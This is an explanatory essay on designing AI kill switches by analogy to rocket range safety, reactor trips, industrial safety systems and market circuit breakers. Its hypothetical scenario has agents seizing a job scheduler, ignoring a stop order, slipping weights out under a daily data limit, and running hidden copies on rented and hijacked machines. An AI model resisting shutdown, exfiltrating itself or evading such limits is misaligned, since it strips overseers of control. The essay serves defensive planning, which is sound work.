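Whether a known destruct system deters an attack depends on what the attacker wants. An army that wants to use the chips has less reason to seize a site if it expects the owner to destroy them first, but an army that only wants to deprive its enemy of the chips would welcome that. The Iranian drone strikes resemble the second case, since they damaged the buildings and did not capture them.

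### Which field to copy for each function

Stock exchanges have a gentler kind of automatic stop. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Traders know the limits and the length of the pause in advance. A halt doesn't require proof that anything is wrong with the market, and a false alarm does little harm.

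However, limits known in advance can cause trouble. In January 2016, China introduced halts in stock trading, triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. They closed the markets early twice in the first week, and regulators suspended the system after four days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. A model with information about its shutdown limits might also act before reaching them.

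Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops for accidents to market halts and reactor trips. For example, many AI agents might compete for computing power faster than people can supervise them, and breaking the link between them would end the problem. For a model that deliberately resists control and can adapt to each response, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and power. A rocket termination system belongs with the automatic stops, because a failing rocket does not adapt to attempts to stop it.

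The choices in this table are inferences.

| Function | Best model | What to copy | Where it falls short for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a stop command work | Range safety | Separate strings and an outside officer | Rockets fly for minutes, datacenters run for years |
| Stopping when a signal or power supply fails | Reactor trips | Breakers that need current to stay closed | Reactor staff normally want the trip to work |
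| Staying ready for years | Industrial safety systems | Regular tests and a target for failures on demand | The targets mainly cover accidental failures |
| Preventing unauthorised destruction | Nuclear weapon locks | Codes kept away from the site | A weapon sits idle, while accelerators work all day |
| Pausing on weak evidence | Stock-market circuit breakers | Short stops with a known end | An exchange controls its own market, but no one controls every copy |
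| Finding copies | None of these | Methods from computer security and police work | Some copies may leave no trace |

Industrial safety systems deserve more attention in discussions of AI kill switches because, like a datacenter's termination system, they sit idle for years until an emergency. The international standard for process plants, IEC 61511, grades them by how often they would fail when needed. The middle grade, used in many plants, allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000, averaged over the time between tests. A datacenter operator could grade its breakers in almost the same way.

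### One site, then eight

Suppose a developer is testing agents at a 200 MW site that serves no outside customers. The agents take over the job scheduler and ignore an order to stop. The only other copy of their weights is on an encrypted drive in a safe.

The developer and the termination authority have agreed in advance that ignoring a stop order is grounds for a shutdown. A controller that the agents cannot reach cuts the outside network connection and then opens the breakers. One breaker sticks, but the second on the same path opens. Meters at the racks fall to zero, and the authority's duty officer can see the readings.

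The network records show that only 30 GB has left the building since training began. A complete copy of the weights would have been 250 GB even if the agents had compressed it to a quarter of its size, so it can't have left over the network. Investigators still need to check that nobody carried a copy out on a drive.

In this version, most rocket range practices work well: limits set in advance, independent equipment, duplicate parts and measurements that confirm the result. The restart has no equivalent, because nobody relaunches a destroyed rocket. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the original conditions. Before closing the breakers, the staff would have to clear the agents' files from every server, including any instructions that could start a hidden copy.

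Now suppose the agents had been sending out the weights for three weeks, staying just under a limit of 50 GB a day. Eight copies are running on rented accelerators in three countries and on a university's hijacked machines. The breakers at the original site open as before and the meters fall to zero, so an engineer would record the termination as a success, but the agents' attacks on other companies continue.

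The authorities now have to find copies faster than new ones appear. If investigators stop a share p of the running copies each day, and each remaining copy then starts r new ones, the number of copies changes daily by a factor of

(1 − p) × (1 + r)

If each remaining copy starts one more every day, investigators must stop over half of them daily to make progress. If they stopped only 40% a day, the eight copies would become about 50 in ten days. But if cloud companies checked their customers' identities so well that each copy started only one new one every ten days, stopping 40% a day would leave less than one copy on average after ten days. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends such checks, which in this example help as much as a much better search would.

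The formula counts only running copies. A copy stored on a drive uses no power and sends no messages, so it could restart after everyone thought the emergency was over.

Some lessons from rockets still apply. Agreed limits would save time, and each datacenter would need a tested way to stop quickly once investigators identified it. An outside authority would be useful too, but it would need agreements with cloud companies and foreign governments instead of a single transmitter. It would also have to watch for new attacks to confirm that the shutdown had worked, because it would have no complete set of meters to read.

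A fast response could even do harm, because shutting down the first site that investigators find might warn the other copies to move. Police who dismantle botnets often try to seize many servers on the same day for this reason. But waiting to shut down many sites together leaves every copy running in the meantime. A safety officer with one rocket never has to choose between acting quickly and waiting to act everywhere at once.

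If the copies spread to thousands of ordinary computers, there may be no good way to stop them. Vermeer found no existing technical tool likely to work reliably against an AI that had spread around the world. Covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take dozens of nuclear explosions, and many datacenter buildings would still shield the equipment inside. AI built to hunt the rogue model remains speculative and might itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most.

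In the second version, the best opportunity to stop the weights from leaving came during the three weeks before the alarm. A 100 GB limit on data sent out over the whole test, in addition to the daily limit, would have cut the connection by the third day, before even a compressed copy of the weights had left the building.
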